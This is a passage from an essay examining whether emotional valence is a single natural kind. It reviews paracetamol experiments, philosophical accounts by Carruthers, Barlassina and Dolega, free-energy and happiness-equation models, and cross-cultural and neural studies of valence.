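Other experiments give this mixed support. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* reports that students who took acetaminophen rated loud blasts of noise as less unpleasant for themselves and for other people. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that the drug also reduced positive empathy (perceiving and sharing other people's pleasure). But Garrison, in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*,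 reports that a standard dose did not reliably change the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures or negative feedback.

*Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses* reports a similar result for social rejection. Unexpected rejection slowed people's hearts whether or not they had taken acetaminophen (paracetamol). As the experiment went on, the control group predicted less often that others would accept them, while the paracetamol group stayed as optimistic as before. The researchers suggest that rejection hurt the paracetamol group less, but the drug might instead have impaired their learning. The systematic review counts this experiment as evidence that paracetamol reduces social pain, which seems too generous.

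None of these later experiments exactly repeats the 2010 or 2015 experiment, and Way worked on both the 2015 and 2019 studies. Ratner, Kaczmarek and Hong (2018), in *Can Over-the-Counter Pain Medications Influence Our Thoughts and Emotions?*, describe a small body of research whose findings need confirming. The effect on people's ratings is therefore plausible but not firmly established, and there is less evidence that the drug changes their bodily reactions.

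If the effect is real, paracetamol seems to make both pleasure and displeasure milder, as if 6 became 5 and −6 became −5 on a scale from −10 to 10. A drug that lowered a single valence signal by 1 would instead turn −6 into −7. Paracetamol might weaken a single valence signal, bringing it closer to zero, but it could also weaken two separate signals. Or it might reduce arousal, as the lower arousal ratings suggest.

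Anyone who infers from paracetamol's effects that valence is a single kind also has to explain why the more selective drugs Panksepp cited, such as benzodiazepines, do not show that there are several kinds. If those drugs act only on the causes of displeasure, paracetamol would have to act at a later stage that all affective states share, and researchers would need to find that stage.

### Comparing unlike options

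To choose between a film and a restaurant, you can imagine each and see which seems more pleasant. According to Barlassina, Carruthers argues that you could do this only if the two pleasures shared a property.

*The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) gives an example that helps test the argument. The numbers in the example stand for how pleasant each choice would be.

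| Choice | If you are hungry | If you are thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5 | −1 |
| Water | 1 | 10 |

If you know that you are hungry, you only need a ranking. You would pick the apple whether it scored 5 or 500, as long as it came first. But suppose you are packing for a walk and don't know whether you will be hungry or thirsty. If *p* is the probability that you will be hungry, the expected pleasantness of the apple is 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. For the water it is *p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*. The apple is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 11/15, or about 73%. You could not work out this threshold from a ranking, because it depends on how much more pleasant one option is than the other in each case.

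Carruthers has good reason to want more than a shared ranking, because people weigh outcomes against their likelihood and the effort involved, and for that they need amounts on a common scale. But these need not be amounts of a feeling. Martínez and Barlassina point out that "value" in models of choice is a technical term for a measure of preference. Such a measure could put dinner and play on one scale however different they felt.

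Someone who thinks pleasures share a common feeling could reply that people seem to choose by noticing how they feel about each imagined option. This is often true, but the brain might convert two different pleasures into a common quantity before comparing them, and introspection would probably not reveal that conversion.

Carruthers also gives valence functions other than comparison. If an apple is more pleasant than you expected, you raise the value you attach to apples. Valence can also draw attention, as when a happy memory of a holiday interrupts dull work. If one signal served all three functions for every pleasure, that would be better evidence of functional unity than comparison alone.

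### A representation, a command or a feeling

Carruthers thinks that valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps or harms an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. The representation does not require concepts. He compares it to the impression that one group of objects is more numerous than another, which animals can have without being able to count. The representation of value can be wrong. If you get sick after eating chicken salad, you may find chicken disgusting for weeks, even if the chicken did not make you sick.

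Barlassina and Hayward think valence is a command. On their view, a pleasant experience has the content "more of me", and an unpleasant one "less of me", where "me" means that type of experience. This explains why someone with a sprained ankle wants the pain to stop, not just the ankle to heal.

On a third account, valence is a felt quality. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, agrees that conscious pleasure has a subtle feel but denies that pleasure consists in that feel, because the gut sends the brain unconscious reward signals about sugar and fat. A defender of the account can answer that these signals are rewards but not pleasures.

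Barlassina tests Carruthers's account with a general and a saint who have saved a village and are proud of it. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint thinks that a servant of God should be humble and finds pride unpleasant. If pride is pleasant because it represents one's actions as good, the saint should enjoy it too. Carruthers replies that the saint makes a second evaluation, that it is bad to feel proud. Barlassina objects that the saint would then have mixed feelings, whereas the saint in the example feels no pleasure. But the example is invented, and a real saint might well have mixed feelings.

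Carruthers uses a gruesome accident as a counterexample to the view that an unpleasant experience commands less of itself. People find the accident horrible, so on this view they should look away, but they cannot help looking. The counterexample is not decisive, because people can disobey a command. Martínez and Barlassina describe a marathon runner whose exhaustion commands less of itself, but who has stronger reasons to continue.

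Martínez and Barlassina also argue that valence is a command because it carries more information about what people will do than about the world. In a 1976 experiment by Mower, people found warmth pleasant when their body temperature was low and unpleasant when it was high. If you knew only that someone was enjoying the temperature, you could not tell how warm they or their surroundings were, but you could predict that they would try to prolong the experience.

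Carruthers could say that the pleasure represents the combination of body temperature and surrounding temperature as good. Martínez and Barlassina object that the brain would then have to represent an awkward "either-or" property: a cold body in warm surroundings or a hot body in cool ones. But both combinations help return the body to its normal temperature, which is a single, useful thing to represent. *Representationalism and olfactory valence* (2025) also favours an account on which valence describes the world, based on how the brain encodes the pleasantness of smells.

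The accounts have different consequences for the four claims of unity.

| Account | Descriptive | Mechanistic | Functional | Phenomenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of value | Good and bad are comparable, but may be separate representations | Not required | Yes: choice, learning and attention | Likely for conscious pleasures |
| Command | Yes, if "more" and "less" form one scale | Not required | Yes: prolonging or ending the experience | Likely: a felt inclination towards the experience |
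| Felt quality | Only if the quality has degrees and an opposite | Not required | Not required | Yes, by definition |

None of the accounts requires mechanistic unity, so the discovery of several mechanisms would weaken Carruthers's evidence without refuting any of the three.

The command account leaves the purpose of valence unclear. Barlassina admits to being puzzled about why evolution produced it, since an animal could survive with only urges directed at the world, such as an urge to eat.

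On this account, the commands also differ in content: dinner commands more of the experience of eating, and play more of the experience of playing. Both commands have the form "more of this", which may or may not be enough for the two experiences to feel alike. In *Pleasantness of a Different Kind*, Walicki (2026) challenges the assumption that valence has the same content in all affective states, and argues from complex emotions that there are several kinds of valence.

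### Valence and value

Dolega argues, partly against Carruthers, that theorists have confused two kinds. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology programme (ESPP, 2026) lists the talk for 2 July. The argument seems to be available only as an abstract, which mentions objections but doesn't give Dolega's replies.

In *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, Dolega ties valence to particular senses and treats only value as general. This fits a claim in *The Role of Valence in Perception* that even supposedly neutral visual experiences usually feel slightly good or bad.

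Some of Dolega's evidence comes from early stages of perception. In the lining of the nose, patches of cells respond in ways related to how pleasant odours are. In the early visual cortex, the difference between responses to positive and negative stimuli depends on the kind of stimulus people see. There is also evidence of Garner interference between colour and valence, where variation in one makes it harder to judge the other.

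These findings do not show that valence itself differs between the senses. Pitch and loudness interfere with each other too, but loudness is still one property. And a cell in the nose could respond to chemicals that usually smell pleasant without causing the pleasantness.

The best reply for the unitary view uses Carruthers's distinction between appraisal and valence. The brain may appraise tastes, sights and injuries in different ways and still produce the same valence, just as a smoke detector and a burglar alarm can ring the same bell. Carruthers can also accept that value is distinct from valence. On his account, the orbitofrontal cortex links valence to what a person perceives or imagines, and nearby regions combine valence with likelihood and effort to estimate an option's overall value. So we would expect valence and value to involve overlapping regions even if every pleasure had the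 same valence.

Dolega also has to explain why the valence of tastes and that of sights belong to one kind if the brain encodes them separately. If they belong together because they feel alike, he has conceded phenomenal unity. If they have nothing important in common, there are more than two kinds.

But the unitary view still needs a general signal that tracks how pleasant things are rather than how much they are worth. Researchers could look for one in patients who choose a foul-tasting medicine or a painful injection because they expect it to cure them. If Carruthers is right, the two treatments should share a signal that grows stronger as they become more unpleasant, however much the patients want to be cured. If Dolega is right, the shared signal should track the value of the cure, and the brain should encode the unpleasantness of the taste and of the injection separately. The brain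 pattern common to four kinds of displeasure is some evidence for Carruthers, but participants in that experiment rated how much they wanted to avoid each stimulus, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two views.

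## Theories that equate valence with prediction error or falling free energy

Carruthers and Dolega disagree about what the brain's general signal tracks, but neither gives an equation for it. Other researchers have proposed equations, and in most of them valence depends on how events compare with what a person expected. If one equation correctly described the pleasures of dinner, play and anticipation, they might have something in common even if different circuits produced them.

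### Prediction error and free energy

A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what happened. Researchers who study rewards give the error a sign. If you expect £2 and receive £3, the error is +£1, and if you receive £1, it is −£1. In perception, the size of the error matters more than its sign, because an unexpected sound need not be better or worse than the expected one. According to the glossary in *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), the brain also scales each error by its precision, the confidence attached to a prediction. A bus that comes three minutes late produces a bigger error in a city where buses are always punctual.

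In these theories, "surprise" is a technical term for how improbable an observation is under a person's model of the world, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that observation's probability. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3.

To calculate surprise exactly, a brain would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise. It equals surprise plus a penalty that grows as a person's beliefs get further from those the evidence best supports.

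Suppose you hear a crash in the kitchen. Beforehand, you would have said there was an 80% chance that only the cat was in there and a 20% chance that there was a burglar. The cat would cause a crash half the time, and a burglar a quarter of the time. The probability of a crash was therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, and its surprise is about 0.80. By Bayes's rule, you should now be 89% confident that it was the cat. If you panic and think the two are equally likely, the penalty is about 0.46 and your free energy is about 1.26. When you calm down and adopt the 89% estimate, your free energy falls to 0.80.

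According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things keep their free energy low. They can do this by changing their beliefs to fit what they sense, or by acting so that what they sense matches what they expect, as when a cold person puts on a jumper.

### Valence as falling free energy

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence as the negative rate of change of free energy, so falling free energy is pleasant and rising free energy is unpleasant. If free energy is 10, 6, 5 and 7 at four successive moments, the three changes give valences of +4, +1 and −2. The last moment is unpleasant even though free energy is still lower than at the start. Lindquist's suggestion that valence depends on how well the brain's model fits its environment would make the last moment more pleasant than the first.

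Joffily and Coricelli also define several emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. A person feels hope when free energy falls faster and faster, and happiness when the fall slows. They feel fear when free energy rises faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise slows. A switch from falling to rising is disappointment, and the reverse is relief. In the series above, the person is happy when the fall slows from 4 to 1, then disappointed when free energy rises. Joffily and Coricelli tested these definitions only in simulations, where hope and fear came with more uncertainty than happiness and unhappiness, as psychologists would expect.

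They also propose that valence helps control how fast an animal learns. Rising free energy is a sign that the world has changed and the animal should learn quickly from new evidence, while falling free energy is a sign that its old beliefs still work. To test this, they simulated an agent watching a slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. The chance of a win was 50% for 100 spins, switched between 90% and 10% every 20 spins for the next 120, and then returned to 50%. With valence and mood turned off, the agent settled on an estimate of 50% and missed the changes. With both turned on, it tracked the changes about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. The simulation is evidence that such a signal would be useful, but not that people feel it as pleasure.

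Joffily and Coricelli calculate valence separately at each level of the brain's model, from simple sensations up to abstract ideas. One event can therefore be pleasant at one level and unpleasant at another, which would explain mixed feelings when a friend gets the job you wanted. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that the higher levels matter more for how people feel, but they give no rule for combining the valences from different levels.

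### Confidence in one's plans

Casper Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, link valence to changes in an agent's confidence in its plans. They treat rising confidence as positive valence and falling confidence as negative. They simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm, a shock in the other and a cue elsewhere that showed which arm had the food. At first the rat checked the cue. As the food kept appearing in the same arm, the rat grew more confident and began to go straight there. When the food and the shock swapped places, its confidence fell and it went back to checking the cue. The rat also kept a running estimate of whether it was in a good or a bad state, so valence could outlast the event that changed it.

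*What is mood?* similarly links positive emotions to more precise predictions about the consequences of one's actions, and helplessness to a loss of precision. This differs from the theory that any fall in free energy is pleasant. For example, a prisoner who gradually becomes certain that no appeal will succeed has a more accurate model of the world but no plan to be confident in.

### The happiness equation

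Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, fitted an equation to what people reported feeling. They scanned 26 people who made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation is:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

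CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they chose that. RPE is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are how much each of these matters, and w₀ is a baseline. The forgetting factor γ makes older events matter less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of £1 won just now.

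All three weights were positive on average, and prediction error had a larger weight than expected value. People are therefore happier when they expect more from a gamble, but the same win then pleases them less. For example, with made-up weights of 3 for expected value and 5 for prediction error, a £1 win adds 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4 points if the gamble was worth £0.50, but only 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.4 points if it was worth £0.80.

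The equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings on average. This is a large share for something as changeable as happiness, although the researchers fitted the weights to each person separately. They found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, and in 18,420 users of a smartphone app. When they used weights from the scanning experiment to predict ratings in the other three experiments, the median share explained was lower, but above 23% in each.

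Rutledge and colleagues found that participants in the scanner earned an average of £28.51 but were no happier at the end than at the start. They conclude that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, rather than on how well they are going. In their equation, however, a guaranteed reward also adds to happiness, even though it involves no surprise once a person has chosen it.

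### Mood as momentum

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea from momentary feelings to moods. If rain has made every tree more fruitful, an animal that finds more fruit than expected on one tree would learn faster by raising its expectations for all the trees than for that tree alone. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood does this. Several good surprises improve the animal's mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations rise faster.

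If the trees yield 4, 5, 6 and then 7 fruits a day, mood should be good while the yield is rising. If the yield then stays at 7, mood should return to baseline once expectations catch up, even though 7 is much better than 4. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* describes mood in such models as tending towards the rate at which available rewards change.

Eldar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two slot-machine games. The games used different machines with similar odds. Among participants with unstable emotions, those who won later preferred the machines they had played after the win, while those who lost preferred the machines they had played before the loss. Their mood seems to have affected how rewarding the machines appeared. Mood did not have this effect on everyone, which makes it harder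 to treat the bias as part of what mood is.

*How mood tunes prediction* combines momentum with free energy by proposing that a person's general sense of how things are going reflects how they expect free energy to change. Replacing reward with free energy is a significant change, because free energy measures how well a model fits, while reward measures how good an outcome is.

### A signal that keeps or discards thoughts

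The researcher Steven Byrnes uses "valence" for a control signal in the brain. His example in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* is the thought that you could open the window. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and you may get up and do it, but if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. He compares this to a bacterium that swims straight while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random direction. He suspects that the signal in humans descends from a similar mechanism in worm-like ancestors.

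Byrnes describes a "final common pathway", a single signal on which many influences converge. The thought of keeping a New Year's resolution by going to the gym might have positive valence, while the thought of a cold, smelly gym has negative valence. Valence therefore belongs to each thought about going to the gym rather than to the activity itself.

This sense of valence differs from pleasantness. Someone who is cold may go upstairs for a sweater because the thought of going includes the warmth to come, even if they don't enjoy the climb. Someone solving an equation may reject the idea of subtracting 3 from both sides without finding it unpleasant. Byrnes's signal is closer to Berridge's wanting than to liking. Byrnes thinks the brain has a separate pleasure signal that helps to determine valence. Evidence for his control signal would therefore support a single currency of motivation but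 leave open whether all pleasures are alike.

Byrnes also rejects the attempt to derive motivation from prediction. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he points out that someone lying in bed can predict equally well what will happen if they get up and what will happen if they stay, and that their choice depends on which future they want.

### An unexpected win

The theories differ on a simple case. A slot machine pays £10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A player who knows the odds loses on one spin and wins on the next.

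| Theory | What changes | Valence of the win |
|---|---|---|
| Falling free energy | Surprise rises from 0.1 to 2.3 | −2.2 at the level that predicts the spins |
| Confidence in plans | Possibly nothing, since the player knew the odds | Positive only if the player becomes more confident about what to do |
| Happiness equation | Prediction error is £10 − £1 = +£9 | Strongly positive |
| Momentum | Rewards are better than expected | Positive |
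| Control signal | The thought of playing again may become more attractive | Positive if the thought stays, but this is motivation |

The first row assumes that the player's beliefs fit the evidence, so that free energy equals surprise. The disagreement comes from two senses of prediction error. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that successful predictions tend to feel good in studies of perception, while positive prediction errors feel good in gambling tasks. In gambling, the sign of the error indicates whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. A win and an equally improbable loss are equally surprising, so surprise alone cannot explain why people prefer the win.

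The crash in the kitchen raises the same problem. Your free energy fell by 0.46 when you concluded that it was probably the cat. If we swap the cat and the burglar in the calculation, your free energy falls by the same amount when you conclude that it was probably the burglar.

### Welcome surprises

Joffily and Coricelli discuss the case of an old friend who lives far away and suddenly appears at your door. The visit violates your expectations about where your friend is, which should be unpleasant. But they propose that it also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people you love, which makes it pleasant overall. In their opposite case, a cyclist is about to hit you. The bicycle moves just as you expect, but the approaching injury violates your expectation of being safe in the street.

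This saves the theory by using "expectation" in an unusual sense. Someone who has lived alone for twenty years probably predicts another evening alone, and may still be delighted by a visitor. If they still "expect" company, that expectation has persisted despite twenty years of contrary evidence and looks much like a desire. Friston's framework replaces desired states with expected ones. An animal's expectations come partly from evolution, and Joffily and Coricelli remark that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not survive long. But then explaining why company is pleasant depends largely on which expectations evolution made hard to revise, and the formula does not specify those.

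Another risk is that a defender could explain any feeling by adding a suitable expectation at some level. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should test the theory together with a particular model of what a person expects. This is a fair answer if researchers specify the model before asking how the person feels.

Some pleasant surprises, such as Joffily and Coricelli's example of jokes, fit the theory better because understanding follows the surprise. *Neural mechanisms of emotion during shifting perspectives and recognizing new information*, a 2025 fMRI study, uses a picture that at first looks like a cluster of black dots. Trying to see it another way raises free energy, and recognising a Dalmatian resolves the difficulty. The study's model is meant to explain interest as well as pleasure. In both examples, the pleasure should come with the solution, whereas an unexpected lottery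 win contains no puzzle to solve.

### Steady comfort and lasting pain

A warm bath can still be pleasant after an hour, when nothing is changing. Joffily and Coricelli's formula makes this state neutral, because it equates valence with how fast free energy is falling, and here free energy is constant. They accept that surprise can be either high or low in a neutral state.

A defender can say that comfort fades more than people think. Eldar and colleagues cite evidence that happiness returns to its baseline even after a lottery win. This is a good reason to include change in a theory of valence, but a bath may still be pleasant when it is less pleasant than at first.

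Another reply is that the bather's state is not really constant, since the body is always drifting slightly and correcting itself. These fluctuations could make some moments pleasant, but they could make the hour pleasant as a whole only if free energy ended lower than it began. Any fall that a later rise reverses cancels out, so the valences in a series always add up to the starting value minus the final one. In the series 10, 6, 5, 7, for example, the valences are 4, 1 and −2, which add up to 3. A person whose free energy was the same on two birthdays would therefore have had exactly as much displeasure as pleasure in the year between them.

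Pain is a harder case. A toothache that has lasted three weeks is predictable and still hurts, like the repeated painful treatment in the objection to Lindquist's suggestion. A defender of the theory could reply that people never stop expecting an uninjured body, so the pain continues to violate a deep expectation. That would keep free energy high, but this theory equates valence with the rate of change in free energy, so a high level is unpleasant only while it is rising. The reply would instead help a theory that equates valence with the level itself.

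Another version of the theory equates valence with the difference between how fast errors fall and how fast the person expected them to fall. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) attributes this version to Sander Van de Cruys and to Julian Kiverstein and colleagues. If a patient expected free energy to fall by 2 today and it does not change, valence is −2. This explains why persistent pain is so discouraging. It also implies that a patient who stops expecting relief will stop feeling bad. Acceptance may make pain easier to bear, but a toothache still hurts when the person expects it to continue.

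Hesp's model can accommodate lasting states more easily, because the simulated rat keeps an estimate of how well it is doing. Joffily and Coricelli include a constant for mood, which can stay positive or negative, but they set its value by hand instead of deriving it from free energy.

The happiness equation accounts better for steady comfort. If someone receives a guaranteed £1 on every trial and γ is 0.61, the weighted total settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about £2.56. Happiness therefore stays above its baseline by 2.56 × w₁ for as long as the payments continue. A guaranteed loss of £1 on every trial would keep it below the baseline by the same amount. Rutledge and colleagues studied small sums of money over a single session, so the equation may not apply to a toothache, but its form rightly allows a constant condition to keep feeling good or bad.

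### Tests and newer models

Experiments that separate the possible causes of happiness suggest that both levels and changes matter. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* compared theories on which valence reflects the reward itself, prediction error, or a comparison with what might have happened. People rated how they felt after making choices and after seeing the outcomes. All three factors contributed, but in the second of two studies the estimated contribution of reward was 0.71, against 0.09 for the comparison and 0.04 for prediction error. The model explained 86% of the variation in ratings after outcomes and 44% after choices.

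This seems to conflict with Rutledge's experiments, in which prediction error was important. The difference may arise because Rutledge and colleagues asked about overall happiness every few trials, whereas feelings about a particular outcome may depend more on how good the outcome is.

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) made the size of a reward independent of its probability, so only the probabilities were worth learning. Participants' happiness followed their errors about probability, not about the amount of reward. An unexpected win pleased them mainly because it taught them something. If someone thinks an option has a 30% chance of winning and it wins, the probability error is 0.7 whether the prize is large or small.

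In 2026, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* applied a version of Rutledge's equation that also allowed for a gradual drift in mood to one laboratory, two online and one clinical dataset. This version explained 47% to 69% of the variation in people's ratings, and prediction error again had a larger weight than expected value. The equation is therefore a reliable summary of how people feel while gambling, but its success in gambling tasks is weak evidence that it also describes how they feel during play or with friends.

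None of these four studies tests Joffily and Coricelli's formula, because they model rewards rather than free energy. Joffily and Coricelli proposed testing it more directly by recording prediction-error signals in the brain, calculating how quickly they change and comparing the result with what people say they feel.

Newer models still define valence in different ways. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adopts a formula from Pattisapu and colleagues, in which valence is the utility a driver got minus the utility they expected. A driver who expected 5 and got 7 has a valence of +2. Arousal is the uncertainty of the driver's beliefs, so a driver who thinks a parked car is equally likely to pull out or stay put is more aroused than one who is 99% sure it will stay. This puts both dimensions of Russell's circumplex into one model, but it again makes steady, expected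 comfort neutral.

*Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) focuses on errors in people's expectations about themselves, and weights each error by how much it matters to their identity. A wrong note would affect a concert pianist more than someone who plays for fun. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (October 2026) ties valence to a rate of change that an organism senses in its own body. On this account, felt valence can misrepresent what is happening to the variables that keep the organism alive.

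### One formula and many circuits

Van de Cruys argues that emotions as different as basic fears, humour and curiosity follow "a single underlying logic", because all of them reflect rising or falling uncertainty. If he is right, the circuits for PLAY and SEEKING could be completely different and still fit the same formula.

A shared formula is not enough for functional unity. If each circuit calculated its own change in free energy and used it only to adjust its own learning, the results would not help a parent choose between dinner and play. Functional unity in Carruthers's sense requires that the outputs affect learning and choice in the same way, and that a unit of one be exchangeable for a unit of another. Joffily and Coricelli's separate levels do not guarantee this. Byrnes's control signal would, but the unity it provides would be a unity of motivation.

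The theories also give valence different functions. It adjusts the speed of learning in Joffily and Coricelli's theory, confidence in plans in Hesp's, and the apparent size of rewards in Eldar's. In Byrnes's, it affects whether a thought survives. One signal might do all four, or the brain might have four signals that researchers have given the same name.

The success of several formulas would not by itself show that valence is several properties. Some formulas may describe the same process at different levels of detail. *Metacognitive Feelings* divides predictive theories of affect into those about regulating the body, such as Barrett's, and those about how prediction errors change, and treats the two as complementary. On this view, the first group explains how the brain produces affect, and the second explains what valence is computationally. Several formulas can also succeed because the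 quantities in them usually change together. When the parent's phone call brings good news, the outcome is better than expected, uncertainty falls and plans look more promising.

Experiments have shown that rewards, prediction errors and comparisons can each raise pleasure ratings, but not yet whether the resulting pleasures are one property or several. To find out, researchers would have to change one of these quantities at a time and check whether equally pleasant results had the same effects on learning and choice.

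## Whether valence is universal across cultures and species

A formula that fits people gambling in a laboratory might not fit a forager in Tanzania or a bumblebee. If valence is one real property, it should probably appear in people who speak unrelated languages, and perhaps in other animals. Finding it across cultures and species would support the view that it is a natural kind, but how strongly depends on why it is so widespread.

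### Words for good and bad

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate things such as boulders, babies and tornadoes on scales including good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Factor analysis reduced the ratings to three main dimensions, which he called evaluation (the largest), potency and activity. Osgood and his colleagues later repeated the work in more than 20 language communities, using adjectives that local speakers supplied, and evaluation usually came first again. People in many cultures evidently judge all sorts of things as good or bad, but these studies asked them to rate things rather than feelings, which they could do without sharing any particular quality of experience.

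The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that every language has exact equivalents of "good", "bad" and "feel". They belong to her list of about 65 meanings that nobody can define in simpler terms. "Sad" and "angry" are not on the list, and she argues that many languages have no exact equivalent of either. "Pleasant" is also not on the list. Wierzbicka would paraphrase it as feeling something good, so on her account pleasantness combines the ideas "feel" and "good", and people also apply "good" to things that are not feelings, such as knives and neighbours. Her evidence comes from close study of a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

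Joshua Jackson, Lindquist and colleagues covered far more languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). They studied colexification, in which a language uses one word for two related concepts, as English uses "funny" for both amusing and strange. One Persian word covers grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, one word covers grief and anxiety. The researchers collected such cases from 2,474 languages and compared the resulting networks of emotion concepts across language families. The networks varied widely, and families from neighbouring regions had more similar ones, perhaps because peoples borrow ways of classifying emotions. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by valence and physiological activation.

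The pattern appears in every language family, so borrowing is unlikely to explain it. This makes it good evidence that people everywhere attend to valence when they name emotions, but weaker evidence about the feelings themselves. Grief and regret might share a word because they feel alike, because both tend to follow a death, or because listeners mostly need to know whether things have gone well or badly.

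### Ratings in 33 societies

*On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (Yik, Mues and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 8,590 university students from 33 societies, conducted in 25 languages. Each student recalled the clearest moment of the previous day and rated how well 16 adjectives described how they had felt.

The researchers kept 11 of the adjectives and concluded that these measured valence and arousal in the same way everywhere. Two of their three measures of fit met the standards they had set, but the third changed by 0.033, above the limit of 0.02. The adjectives may therefore not have worked equally well in every language.

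On the circumplex, valence and arousal are independent, but a model that assumed this did not fit best in any of the 33 samples. Overall, the more pleasant the moment students recalled, the more aroused they recalled feeling. Among the 1,589 who recalled unpleasant moments, the degree of unpleasantness had almost no correlation with arousal (0.02). The best model for Finland explained 5% of the variation in arousal, and the best model for Beijing explained 43%.

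A change of slope at the neutral point is roughly what we would expect if positive affect were a kind in its own right. But 14 of the samples showed no such change, and in the models that included one, its position was set at neutral in advance. Yik and colleagues point out that some of their words for arousal, such as "determined", sound positive, and that people remember pleasant moments more readily; in Oman, almost nobody recalled an unpleasant one.

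Cultures also differ in which feelings people want. Yik and colleagues cite the psychologist Jeanne Tsai's finding that people in Western societies tend to prefer excited pleasures and people in Asian societies calm ones. Yet arousal rose with valence in all 33 samples, and the link was especially strong in Beijing and Indonesia, which is not what one would expect if pleasant moments themselves were excited in the West and calm in Asia. People can apparently prefer different pleasures and still agree about which states are pleasant.

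Cultures may also differ in whether good and bad feelings exclude each other. Yuri Miyamoto, Yukiko Uchida and Phoebe Ellsworth reported in 2010 that Japanese students had more mixed feelings than Americans about pleasant events, though not about unpleasant ones. Someone who is promoted but thinks first of the colleagues who were not may well feel glad and uneasy at once. Russell could again reply that such people switch between the two feelings.

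Yik and colleagues cannot settle this, because they calculated valence by subtracting each student's average unpleasant rating from their average pleasant rating. A student who rated every pleasant and unpleasant word 4 would get the same score, 0, as one who rated them all 1.

People from different cultures can use the same valence scale and still rate particular expressions differently. In *Cross-cultural emotion recognition and evaluation of Radboud faces database*, Indian and Dutch raters gave similar valence ratings to happy, neutral and fearful faces, but the Indian raters rated surprised, disgusted, angry and sad faces more positively.

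### When nobody supplies the emotion words

In the classic studies of facial expressions, Paul Ekman's team showed people photographs and had them choose from a short list of emotions. *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space* describes the constructionist objection that such a list forces people to report an emotion when they may have seen only an action or a bodily state. Studies with freer tasks have found much weaker evidence that people everywhere recognise the same emotions.

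Maria Gendron and colleagues tested this with the Himba, a remote ethnic group in Namibia. They played sounds that English speakers had made to express nine emotions and asked listeners to describe each sound in their own words. According to *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, Americans recognised all nine more often than chance, but the Himba recognised only amusement. However, the Himba listeners' words tended to match the sounds in valence.

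This may explain why the older studies succeeded. A listener who hears laughter and must choose between "amusement" and "fear" only needs to tell good from bad. Gendron's team therefore argued that perceiving valence can be mistaken for recognising a specific emotion. The two groups of listeners also differed in schooling and language, which may have widened the gap between them.

*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies of the Hadza of Tanzania. The only face they matched to the expected emotion with any consistency was a wide-eyed, gasping one. Lindquist adds that the Hadza describe emotions as bodily pain, tension or changes in temperature, and connect them with immediate needs, such as getting away from an elephant. Pain is unpleasant even when no one calls it unpleasant, so the Hadza may have feelings with valence without treating valence as the main thing about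 an emotion.

*Universal and culture-tuned neural codes for vocal emotion* (Koeda, Cagna and colleagues, 2026) compared brain activity in 22 East Asian and 19 European listeners. They were scanned in Glasgow while hearing Japanese and Canadian actors make angry, sad, neutral, happy and pleased sounds. The researchers used a decoder to identify the emotion from brain activity; chance accuracy was 20%. In one auditory region, the decoder was right about 31% of the time for sad voices, but only 20% for happy ones and 17% for angry ones. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups anywhere in the brain.

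The word "universal" in the title seems too strong. The decoder learned each listener's patterns separately, so it could have done equally well in both groups even if their patterns had nothing in common. It also sorted sounds into five emotions rather than as good or bad, although the listeners rated each sound as positive, neutral or negative. To test for a shared valence code, researchers would have to train a decoder on the East Asian listeners and apply it to the Europeans.

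### Reward and punishment systems

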